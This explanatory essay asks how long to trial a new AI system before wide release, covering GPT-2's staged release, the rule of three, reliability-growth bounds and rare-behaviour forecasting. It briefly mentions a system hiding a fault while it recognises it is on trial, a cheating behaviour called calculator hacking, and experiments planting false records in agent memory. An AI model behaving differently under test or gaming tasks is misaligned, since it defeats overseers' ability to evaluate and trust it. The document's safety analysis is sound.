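# How long to trial a new AI system before wide release, and what evidence justifies ending the trial

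## What a trial window is and what it is for

Companies that build advanced AI systems usually release a new one first to their own staff, then to selected outside customers or researchers, and finally to the general public. Google took this approach in September 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, as Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

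People disagree about how long a trial window should last. Suppose a developer proposes a three-month trial of a new system with a limited group, and a critic asks for a year. It is hard to judge either proposal until both people have said what should happen during the trial and how anyone would know that it had happened.

The trial window is the period in which only a limited group can use the system. Confinement means the limits during that period on who may use the system, where, with which tools and with which permissions, such as running code, sending email or reaching the open internet. Exposure is the amount of use the system has had during the trial, counted in sessions, tasks or hours of operation. Wide deployment begins when the general public, or any customer who pays, can use the system. A release gate is a decision point with stated conditions that must hold before access widens.

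Internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use a model for real work, normally starts before the trial window does. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The first review therefore happens before any customer has seen the model. Such a review is a release gate in the full sense only if its conditions were written down beforehand.

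### What the time can buy

One reason to hold a trial is to find faults, above all critical faults: flaws in the system or its safeguards serious enough that wide deployment should wait for the fix. Most faults come to light through use, and the calendar matters mainly because use takes time. Two hundred people who each run ten sessions a day produce 180,000 sessions in ninety days. Twenty thousand people at the same rate pass that figure on the first day. A developer whose only aim is to find faults of this sort should name a number of sessions and let the number of weeks follow from it. (Some faults need months to appear however heavy the use, and for those the critic has a point.)

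A developer may also need the trial period to build and test safeguards, the measures around a model that block, limit or detect harmful use or harmful actions. How long this takes depends on the engineering, and adding testers does little to shorten it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, paused the general release of new advanced models in late 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Scripps News in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Repairs also have to wait until testers find the faults. If testers find a fault in week eleven of a twelve-week trial, the developer has a week to fix it and no time to check that the repair works.

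People outside the trial may also need time to prepare. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) use "adaptation" for changes in the rest of society that reduce the harm from an AI capability once it has spread. They group these changes by the stage at which each interrupts the harm. With AI-written phishing emails, for instance, a company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, or plant false documents on its servers so that a successful thief learns less. They recommend staged release, in which each step reaches more people or adds more capability, because it gives society more time to adapt.

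Software patching is the clearest case. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity, and 304 critical findings that OpenAI sent to the maintainers of the Linux operating system with proposed patches. Mozilla had begun to issue fixes. How long a window for this purpose should last depends on how quickly Mozilla and the Linux maintainers publish fixes and how quickly everyone else installs them, and OpenAI controls almost none of this.

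Other kinds of preparation are far slower. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. No trial will last decades, so a developer that justifies a window by saying outsiders need time to adapt should name the specific preparation it is waiting for. The argument also weakens once rivals offer something similar, because outsiders then face the capability whether or not this developer waits.

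So the developer with the three-month plan may want the trial to find faults, and may have enough testers to find the common ones in six weeks. The critic may be thinking of hospitals that take most of a year to update their software. More trial data would not settle their disagreement, because they want the time for different things.

### GPT-2 and the nine months of 2019

Later writers on staged release often discuss GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the trained model because of concerns about malicious uses, and would publish a much smaller one as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The reception was mixed. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts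 on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the response of academic language researchers as largely negative, with some holding that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI wanted media attention.

OpenAI went on to release four sizes of the model over nine months. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Larger versions generally wrote better. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the sequence of releases and the reasons for it.

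| 2019 | Model released | Published with it or alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The announcement and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the process, and a model-sharing agreement for others to reuse |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, and the final report |

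OpenAI ran two trials of GPT-2 at the same time. It released the smaller models to the public and watched what people did with them, while four research groups studied the larger models under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. The research groups' work is the closer precedent for a present-day trial window. Cornell University studied how readers respond to machine-written disinformation, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's output after the model had further training on specialised text.

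One reassuring finding came from the Cornell group, which asked people to rate the credibility of generated text out of ten. The scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. In its November announcement, OpenAI wrote that the small last increase made it more inclined to release the largest model. It is sensible to ask before each release what the next step adds to what people already have, but a long run of small steps can add up to a large change without any one of them looking alarming.

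Other results pointed the other way. The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on material from four extremist ideologies and obtained usable propaganda for each. Detection improved during the nine months. On the least restricted output, the simple detector from May told machine text from human text with 88% accuracy for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. A better detector reached about 95% on the largest model by November, but OpenAI conceded that it was not good enough to use alone. The company had written in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or more. If the window was meant for building a working detector, it closed before one was ready.

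OpenAI also searched public forums for signs of misuse. It found talk about spam and phishing, but no code or real plans, and the talk had declined by mid-May. This is some evidence against misuse by amateurs, but little evidence about governments or organised criminals, whose work Solaiman and colleagues admitted they could not easily observe. The evidence is also limited because the public could download only the smaller models until November.

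By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and between August and November other developers released larger models. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, saying it wanted to give the field a complete test case. By then the delay can have protected little. MIT Technology Review noted that OpenAI judged both staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating. But the final report also called for principled ways to weigh harms against benefits, because doing so before publication had proved difficult. The August plan named no credibility score or detection rate that would have stopped the last release, so OpenAI could treat the propaganda result as a known limitation and go ahead.

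### How "staged release" changed its meaning

OpenAI released four GPT-2 models to the public as weights (files containing a model's parameters). Anyone could download them, and OpenAI could not recall the copies. It could therefore release increasingly capable models in stages, but it could not release the full model to the public gradually.

Most of the strongest models now stay on the developer's own servers, and users reach them through a website or a programming interface. The developer can widen access to a finished model in steps, each with more users, more tools and fewer restrictions. It can also withdraw the system or return users to an earlier version, which is called a rollback. The meaning of "staged release" has broadened to cover all of this, and in 2024 Bernardi and colleagues described it simply as making a system gradually more widely available.

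Irene Solaiman, the lead author of the GPT-2 report, wrote *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) after moving to the AI company Hugging Face. The paper sets out six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. The more open the level, the more thoroughly outsiders can study a system and the less control the developer has over misuse. Staged release fits the list a little awkwardly because it describes how access changes over time, and a staged system may pass through several of the other levels.

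The change affects what a trial can prove. In 2019 OpenAI had to use smaller models to predict how a larger one would behave, and the falling detection rates showed that important properties change with size. A developer that widens access to a single model tests the same model it will later sell. The uncertainty is now whether results from the trial's participants will hold for the public, who will ask for different things and include people with worse intentions.

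The trial window for a downloadable model may also end early because someone leaks the weights. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later. Solaiman reports that someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. Meta's Llama model leaked a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request. A developer planning a three-month trial therefore needs to be able to keep the weights private for that long.

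Solaiman wrote in 2023 that staged releases had no standardised time frame, and that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. Three months and a year both fit that range, so the developer and the critic cannot settle their disagreement by appealing to standard practice.

### Ending on a date, ending on evidence

A trial window can end on a set date. Scripps News reports that Anthropic has adopted a fixed 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model in research on future models. The rule covers research rather than public release, but it illustrates this kind of window because the wait ends on schedule regardless of what anyone has learned. Customers can plan around a date, and a developer that has announced one cannot quietly shorten the window. However, a set date does not ensure that anyone tests the system before then.

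A window can also end on evidence instead of a set date. Anthropic's pause on general release, for example, lasts until the safety measures have caught up. This has the advantage of tying the window's length to its purpose, but somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, criticizes a related Anthropic decision, the postponement of its next training run. It argues that outsiders never saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone judges when its security and alignment work is ready. This objection is fair wherever the conditions are unwritten or the developer is the only judge, but a developer can remedy both.

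Plans can mix the two with different defaults. In August 2019, OpenAI's default was to release the largest GPT-2 "in a few months", though it said a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that developers wait by default before using much more capable models to build their successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days that a qualified outside agency could extend, with an exception for safety work.

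The difference shows when there is little evidence. Under OpenAI's 2019 plan, finding no sign of misuse on the forums led to release, even though the forums could not reveal the most capable attackers. A plan that holds a system back until someone has shown that the conditions are met would prolong the wait instead. That is safer, but it can also keep a harmless system from people who would benefit from it.

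For the developer who proposed three months, a combined plan might rule out wide deployment until ninety days have passed, the trial has supplied an agreed number of sessions, the safeguards have passed an agreed test, and certain software makers have issued their patches. The ninety days give some protection against faults that nobody thought to write a condition for. The conditions prevent the developer from ending the trial after ninety days in which hardly anyone used the system. The critic might accept this plan in place of the year, unless they fear a fault that takes most of a year to appear.

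## How much use a trial supplies, and what a clean record proves

A plan that ends a trial after an agreed number of sessions needs some way of choosing the number. The calculation begins with the rate of a fault, meaning the share of sessions in which it causes a failure. Suppose a fault makes one session in 1,000 go wrong. A single session then passes cleanly with probability 0.999, two in a row with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and so on. If p stands for the rate, the chance that testers meet the fault at least once in n sessions is

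1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 in 1,000, a trial of 1,000 sessions has a 63% chance of encountering the fault, and a trial of 3,000 sessions has a 95% chance. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) derives the same formula for programs such as flight controls, with inputs in place of sessions. The formula holds if p stays constant and each session's outcome is independent of the others. The second condition fails in most real trials, but assuming it makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

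### The rule of three

Developers usually know how many sessions they have run without a failure, and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual method is to find the rate p at which n sessions would produce no failures only 5% of the time, and to treat any higher rate as ruled out. This rate satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

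Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can claim only that the death rate is probably below 1 in 100. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) put the rule more concretely, saying that if a drug reaction appears in none of n patients, it could quite possibly appear in three of the next n.

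The rule also applies to safety tests of AI models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AdvBench, a public set of 520 test prompts. If a model produces nothing harmful on any of them, the upper bound on its harm rate is about 1 in 174. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take almost 3,000 prompts. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, does not conclude that such tests are worthless. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails once in 200 prompts as from one that fails once in 100, so it is good evidence for the safer of the two. But it is only 1.3 times as likely from a model that fails once in 2,000 as from one that fails once in 1,000, so it is hardly any evidence about rare harms.

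A single failure does not make a trial useless either. After one failure in n sessions the 95% bound is about 4.7/n, and after two it is about 6.3/n, provided that nobody has changed the system in the meantime. (Repairs during the trial need a different calculation.)

### A trial with 10,000 users

Suppose the developer with the three-month plan recruits 10,000 users who each run 20 sessions a day. A 90-day trial would then produce 18 million sessions. If none of them fails, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1 in 6 million. The critic's one-year trial would produce 73 million sessions, and if none failed, the bound would be about 1 in 24 million.

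Even at these low rates, a widely used system could fail many times a day. If the public runs 2 billion sessions a day after wide deployment, a rate of 1 in 6 million would mean about 333 failures a day, and a rate of 1 in 24 million about 82. The extra nine months therefore cut the bound to about a quarter. If the developer instead kept the trial to ninety days but recruited 100,000 users, the trial would supply 180 million sessions and the bound would drop to about 33 failures a day. On these assumptions, recruiting more users lowers the bound further than extending the trial, and the developer has the answer nine months sooner.

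The first formula gives the chance that each version of the trial meets a fault of a particular rate.

| Rate of the fault | 10,000 users, 90 days | 10,000 users, one year | 100,000 users, 90 days | Failures a day after wide deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 83% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 200 |
| 1 in 100 million | 16% | 52% | 83% | 20 |
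| 1 in 1 billion | 2% | 7% | 16% | 2 |

Three months is more than enough for faults that occur once in a million uses, since the 10,000 users would have a 95% chance of encountering such a fault in the first fifteen days. The critic's year-long trial helps most with faults that occur between about once in 10 million and once in 100 million uses. Users are unlikely to encounter a one-in-a-billion fault in either trial, although it would occur twice a day once everyone had the system.

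The figure of 333 failures a day is the top of the range that the trial leaves open, not a forecast, and the true number may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the 95% bound to be on the safe side can lead to errors in later predictions or decisions. It recommends using the whole range of plausible rates and whatever else is known about the event. How much the bound matters also depends on the type of failure, since a developer could accept 333 badly formatted spreadsheets a day but not 333 deleted company databases.

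The bound also covers only the failures that someone would have noticed. If users and monitoring software catch one failure in ten, 18 million sessions with no reported failure are only as informative as 1.8 million in which every failure would be caught, and the trial cannot rule out about 3,300 failures a day. Butler and Finelli point out that checking whether a program's answer is right often takes much longer than producing it. This is a serious problem for AI systems that write long reports or thousands of lines of code, because a user may not discover an error for weeks.

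Readers therefore need more than a percentage to assess a developer's claim of a clean record. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) includes an audit of how AI developers report results at or near zero. If a developer reports 0% without saying how many attempts it made or how it rounded, readers cannot tell whether any attempts failed or calculate a bound on the failure rate. A count of attempts can also mislead. The OpenAI result in the audit came from repeated runs of one task, which are not equivalent to the same number of runs on different tasks. Readers also need to know how the developer chose the test cases, which behaviour it was looking for and what it counted as an error.

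### The limits of proof by testing

To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would have to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 2 billion, which requires 6 billion clean sessions. The 10,000 users would need 82 years to supply them.

Aviation engineers met this problem long ago. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would need to run, on average, to produce one failure at the similar rate of one in a billion ten-hour flights. It would take over a million years with one copy of the system,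 and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

Littlewood and Strigini begin with an observer who has no prior belief about the system's failure rate. After t hours without a failure, this observer should give the system a probability of t/(t + s) of surviving another s hours. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure would therefore get an even chance of reaching 2,000.

The same reasoning works for sessions. At 2 billion sessions a day, the public would get through the trial's 18 million in about 13 minutes. An observer who knew only that the ninety-day trial was clean should therefore expect an even chance of a failure in the first 13 minutes of full-scale use. If the critic's year were also clean, that would rise to 53 minutes. After the ninety-day trial, the same observer would put even odds on the long-run number being above or below 77 failures a day, which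 is a more useful figure for planning than 333.

Developers know more than this observer, because they know how they built the system and how their earlier models behaved. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this knowledge is enough. If all we know about a company's method is that it has succeeded n times out of n, they put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five successful launches that chance is 6/7, far below the confidence needed when a fault could be critical. Even this figure assumes that the new product closely resembles the old ones, and people want to trial a new AI system largely because it doesn't. Littlewood and Strigini also give the example of an engineer who wants to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand. To reach that conclusion, the engineer has to believe it almost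 fully before the test begins.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, but acknowledges that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

The best-known modern calculation concerns self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. In practice, some of the cars would be involved in fatal crashes, so the company would have to estimate their death rate instead. Estimating it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles,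 or about 400 years with the same fleet.

Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. This takes less driving than the same test for deaths because reported injuries were about 70 times as common. Similarly, an AI trial can show whether a system often loses files or misreads instructions, but it cannot show by itself that a catastrophic failure is rare enough, even if it runs nine months longer.

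### When failures cluster by user

All of these calculations treat sessions as independent, whoever runs them. Littlewood and Strigini warn that reliability varies considerably between users, and that the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. An accountant who runs 20 sessions a day mostly asks for similar things. If the first hundred sessions go well, the next hundred probably will too, so they add little to what the developer knows.

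Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by the design effect. It equals 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of sessions per user and r is the correlation between sessions by the same user. For a rare fault, r is roughly the chance that a user who has encountered the fault once will encounter it again in any given other session. Suppose r is 0.01, so an affected user encounters the fault about once every hundred sessions.

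In ninety days each user runs 1,800 sessions, and the design effect is 1 + 1,799 × 0.01, or about 19, so the 18 million sessions are equivalent to about 0.95 million independent ones. In a year each user runs 7,300 sessions and the design effect rises to about 74, so the 73 million sessions are equivalent to about 0.99 million independent ones, and the extra nine months add only about 0.04 million.

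| Trial | Sessions | Effective sessions | Failures a day still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 users, 90 days | 18 million | 0.95 million | 6,330 |
| 10,000 users, one year | 73 million | 0.99 million | 6,080 |
| 100,000 users, 90 days | 180 million | 9.5 million | 633 |

A fault may affect only one kind of user, such as people who write in two alphabets at once. If it occurs in 1% of their sessions, a ninety-day trial that includes even one such person will almost certainly find it. If none of 10,000 users meets the fault, the rule of three, applied to people instead of sessions, implies that at most 3 in 10,000 users are of the affected kind. At that upper limit, the fault would cause 3 failures per million sessions, or 6,000 a day at 2 billion sessions a day. This is the limit that the two trials with 10,000 users are approaching. Keeping the same 10,000 people for another nine months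 cannot reveal a fault that affects only kinds of user not among them.

Most of the benefit also comes early. With r at 0.01, the first week of the trial is worth about 0.59 million effective sessions and the first month about 0.86 million. After that, a developer who wants to learn more should look for new kinds of user before extending the trial with existing ones. Recruiting 90,000 more people helps only if they use the system differently. If they all work for the same bank, their sessions may be so similar that together they count as little more than one heavy user.

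These figures are approximate because nobody knows r in advance and it differs from fault to fault. A fault that occurs at random has an r close to zero, and the earlier, more hopeful bounds apply to it. A fault that breaks a particular customer's daily routine may have an r of 0.5 or more. The formula also assumes that users' habits stay the same. Over a year, some users will change jobs or take on new tasks, which restores some of the value of the critic's plan.

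Real trials are further complicated because some people use a system far more than others. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a similar problem in experiments that planted false records in the memory of AI agents. One part of the study recorded no events in 141 trials, which would put the upper bound on the event rate at 2.65% if the trials were independent. But the trials fell into nine groups, and with a correlation of 0.1 within groups, they provided about as much evidence as 40 independent ones, which raised the bound to 8.8%. An earlier draft calculated 57 effective trials by treating the groups as equal in size, so accounting for their uneven sizes reduced the effective number by almost a third. The loss is likely to be similar if a few enthusiasts run most of the sessions in a developer's trial.

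### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once millions of people use a model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to predict such behaviour from a small test.

A language model's answers vary between attempts, so a prompt that gets a refusal on the first attempt may get a dangerous answer on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. An ordinary test records only whether each prompt passed or failed. By running the same prompt many times, a tester can also learn how close it came to failing. For a specific piece of harmful text, the tester can read its probability directly from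 the model with less computation.

The tester takes the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities and measures how quickly the maximum rises as the sample grows. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 10^−6 chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will shrink by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 a chance of about 1 in 60. This means that −log(−log p) for the worst prompts rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Jones and colleagues justify the line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records and maxima.

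To test the method, they generated up to 100,000 prompts asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from a small sample, and compared them with the results for the rest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of sample sizes, the forecast for the single worst prompt was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. It was too low, which gives the developer false confidence, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous, because many small chances add up.

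A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but the forecast is still useful when the alternative is to assume that an unseen failure will never happen. A larger weakness is that Jones and colleagues never tested a forecast for more than about 1,000 times the original sample. For the worked trial of 18 million sessions, that would cover the first nine days of wide deployment. They expect the trend to continue beyond that, but checking would require millions or billions of test prompts. They also drew the small and large samples from the same source, whereas after a real launch the public asks for new things and attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail.

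Work in 2026 has made parts of the method more efficient or more precise. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each prompt's risk more efficiently. Using 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts, it reliably predicted the worst risks in the other 70%, although predicting from a trial to public use is a much larger extrapolation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains AI agents so that their worst cases are easier to forecast from a few tasks.

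Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. To estimate how often a model writes absurdly long answers, they first find the prompts that produce, for example, the longest tenth of answers, then search similar prompts for even longer answers. Three steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, give an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. They could estimate such probabilities with as few as 200 test runs. However, a computer generates the prompts from a mathematical recipe, and Eshra and colleagues say the results are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the public would see the behaviour.

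OpenAI has taken the opposite approach and started from real user conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an older ChatGPT model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write its own. They counted the bad replies and compared the counts with what happened after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four launches. For most kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted rate was within two to five times the real one. Where a rate changed by at least half between models, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

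It had less success when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall. A form of cheating called calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast, at 35.2 cases per 100,000 conversations instead of 1.7. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, especially in how tools behaved, and think that better engineering can reduce them.

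Replaying old conversations lets a developer test a new system on a lot of realistic use before the trial begins, from a far wider range of people than 10,000 testers. But the rule of three still applies. Williams and colleagues set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of conversations, which is what the rule gives for a clean sample of 100,000. At 2 billion sessions a day, a fault just below that threshold would cause almost 60,000 failures a day. The old conversations also come from people using the old model. If the new system can do work that nobody could previously give to an AI, the developer will have no record of what people ask for when they give it that work, and will have to learn this from the trial.

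## What a year would find that three months would miss

A year-long trial would find some critical faults that a three-month trial would miss, but not others, depending on what exposes each fault. Many faults appear once people have used the system enough times. Others appear only after months have passed, when a determined attacker looks for them, or when a very large number of copies run at once. A system may also hide a fault for as long as it recognises that it is on trial, and it can do so as easily for a year as for three months.

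### Faults that appear with use

Testers don't need a year to find a fault like calculator hacking if they check for it. At the rate Williams and colleagues recorded after release, the 10,000 users in the worked trial would produce about 70 cases on the first day.

Developers repair faults as testers find them, so the rule of three, which assumes an unchanged system, no longer applies. In 1996 two researchers at the London firm Adelard worked out how unreliable a system can still be after this kind of trial and repair. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, start with a single fault that causes a failure in a share x of sessions. The chance that nobody has met it after t sessions is about e^(−xt), where e is roughly 2.718. If nobody has met it, it goes on causing failures at rate x. If somebody has, the developer has fixed it and it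 causes none. On average, then, its contribution to the failure rate after t sessions is

x × e^(−xt)

Testers will almost certainly have found a very common fault, and a very rare one hardly matters. The worst case lies between them. The derivative of the expression with respect to x is e^(−xt) × (1 − xt), which equals zero when x = 1/t. A fault with that rate contributes 1/(e × t), and a fault with any other rate contributes less. If the system began with N faults, its expected failure rate after t sessions is therefore at most

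N/(e × t)

Suppose the system in the 10,000-user trial starts with 20 critical faults. After ninety days and 18 million sessions, the bound is 20/(2.718 × 18 million), or about 1 failure in 2.4 million sessions. At 2 billion sessions a day after wide deployment, that bound would be 818 failures a day. After a year and 73 million sessions, the bound would be 202 failures a day, about a fourfold improvement, because the trial would have included about four times as many sessions. If the developer recruited 100,000 users for ninety days, the bound would fall to 82 failures a day.

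A guarantee can become four times better without the system improving as much. The table below gives the expected failures per day from 20 faults with the same rate.

| Rate of each fault | If nobody fixes any | After 90 days of trial and repair | After a year of trial and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 40,000 | under 1 | under 1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 4,000 | 661 | 3 |
| 1 in 18 million | 2,222 | 818 | 39 |
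| 1 in 73 million | 548 | 428 | 202 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 40 | 39 | 37 |

The extra nine months make testers much more likely to find faults that occur about once in 10 million sessions. They help very little with faults that occur once in a million sessions, because the developer has already fixed those by the end of the first three months. They also add almost nothing for faults that occur once in a billion, which testers will probably not meet in either trial.

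The figure of 20 is a guess. Engineers can estimate the number of faults in an ordinary program from its length, but nobody has an equivalent method for a large neural network. The fourfold improvement holds whatever the number of faults is. The bound is also an average, so an unlucky developer could do worse. Most developers should do better, because the worst case requires every fault to have the same, least favorable rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the bound is about 4.2 times too high if the rates are spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale) over five orders of magnitude. They later derived a less pessimistic version for a different spread of rates in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*.

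The assumptions behind the bound are more worrying. One is that the developer fixes each fault the first time it causes a failure. If it takes five failures to work out what went wrong, the bound is five times higher, at about 4,100 failures a day after ninety days. Another is that fixing one fault doesn't change the others. This is doubtful when the fix involves retraining a model, since the same parameters produce the rest of its behaviour.

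If a repair on day 83 introduces a new fault, users have only seven days, or 1.4 million sessions, to find it. If they miss it, it could cause up to 526 failures a day after wide deployment, compared with at most 41 for a missed fault that had been there from the start. A developer who has to repair something important in the last week therefore has a good reason to extend the trial by weeks, but not by nine months.

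Bishop and Bloomfield also assume that people keep using the system in the same way. They checked the bound against records from several real systems, including a telephone switching system. Its average time between failures was sometimes over ten times better than the bound. The average later fell, apparently because engineers were installing the equipment at new sites, where a different configuration or pattern of use could trigger faults that hadn't appeared at the earlier sites.

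Brady, Anderson and Ball independently reached a similar result in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, and saw the same thing in their own software work. A team of testers progresses rapidly and then slows down, but somebody new who takes over often finds important bugs quite quickly. Brady and colleagues recommend having testers work in parallel instead of one after another. This is another reason to add new groups of users before extending the trial.

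### Very rare faults at IBM

Some faults are so rare that a single machine might run for thousands of years without triggering them. *Cleanroom Software Engineering* (Mills, Dyer and Linger, 1987) summarises data from Edward Adams's study at IBM of faults that customers reported between 1975 and 1980. In stable, released products, the most troublesome faults each caused a failure about once in 18 months of operation, and the rarest caused one less than once in 5,000 years. More than half of the faults would each cause a failure less than once in 1,500 years.

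If each user in the worked trial counts as one of IBM's machines, ninety days supply about 2,500 machine-years and a year supplies 10,000. The short trial then has a 39% chance of encountering a fault that causes one failure in 5,000 machine-years, and the long one an 86% chance. This supports the critic's case for a longer trial, but Mills and colleagues report that IBM could have removed more than 60% of the faults and reduced failures by less than 3%. Looking for rare faults is worthwhile only if one of them might be catastrophic, and Adams's failure rates do not measure how much harm each failure did.

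Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same work, that testing cannot find the faults behind about a third of failures. He bases this on the finding that a third of the customer reports concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months. He seems to assume that a third of the faults caused a third of the failures, which is hard to reconcile with the 3% figure. But he is right that a developer cannot find most of these faults by testing before release, and a year's trial with only a few hundred testers would not find most of them either.

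### Faults that need months to pass

Experienced users can trigger faults that beginners cannot. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) describes one of its software faults, which appeared only if the operator entered an unusual sequence of keystrokes within eight seconds. Operators needed practice before they could type that fast. The machine entered service in 1982, and the first incident came in June 1985.

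The advice about recruiting new users doesn't apply here, because new operators would have been slow too. People who use AI systems also change with practice. An office manager who reads every email that an AI agent drafts in the first week may be sending them unread by the sixth month, and mistakes will reach customers only then. A developer can see some of this change sooner by recruiting people who already rely heavily on the previous model, unless the system does something entirely new.

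Emotional dependence on a chatbot may also take months to develop. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI with 981 participants. They asked each participant to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned the mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and the type of topic (personal, impersonal or the participant's choice).

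Participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. They also socialised less with other people and showed more signs of compulsive use. The researchers adjusted for how people had scored at the start, but participants chose how long to talk, so their difficulties may have partly caused the heavy use. At average levels of use, the two voice versions led to less dependence than text. Fang and colleagues warn that these advantages faded among people who used the chatbot more.

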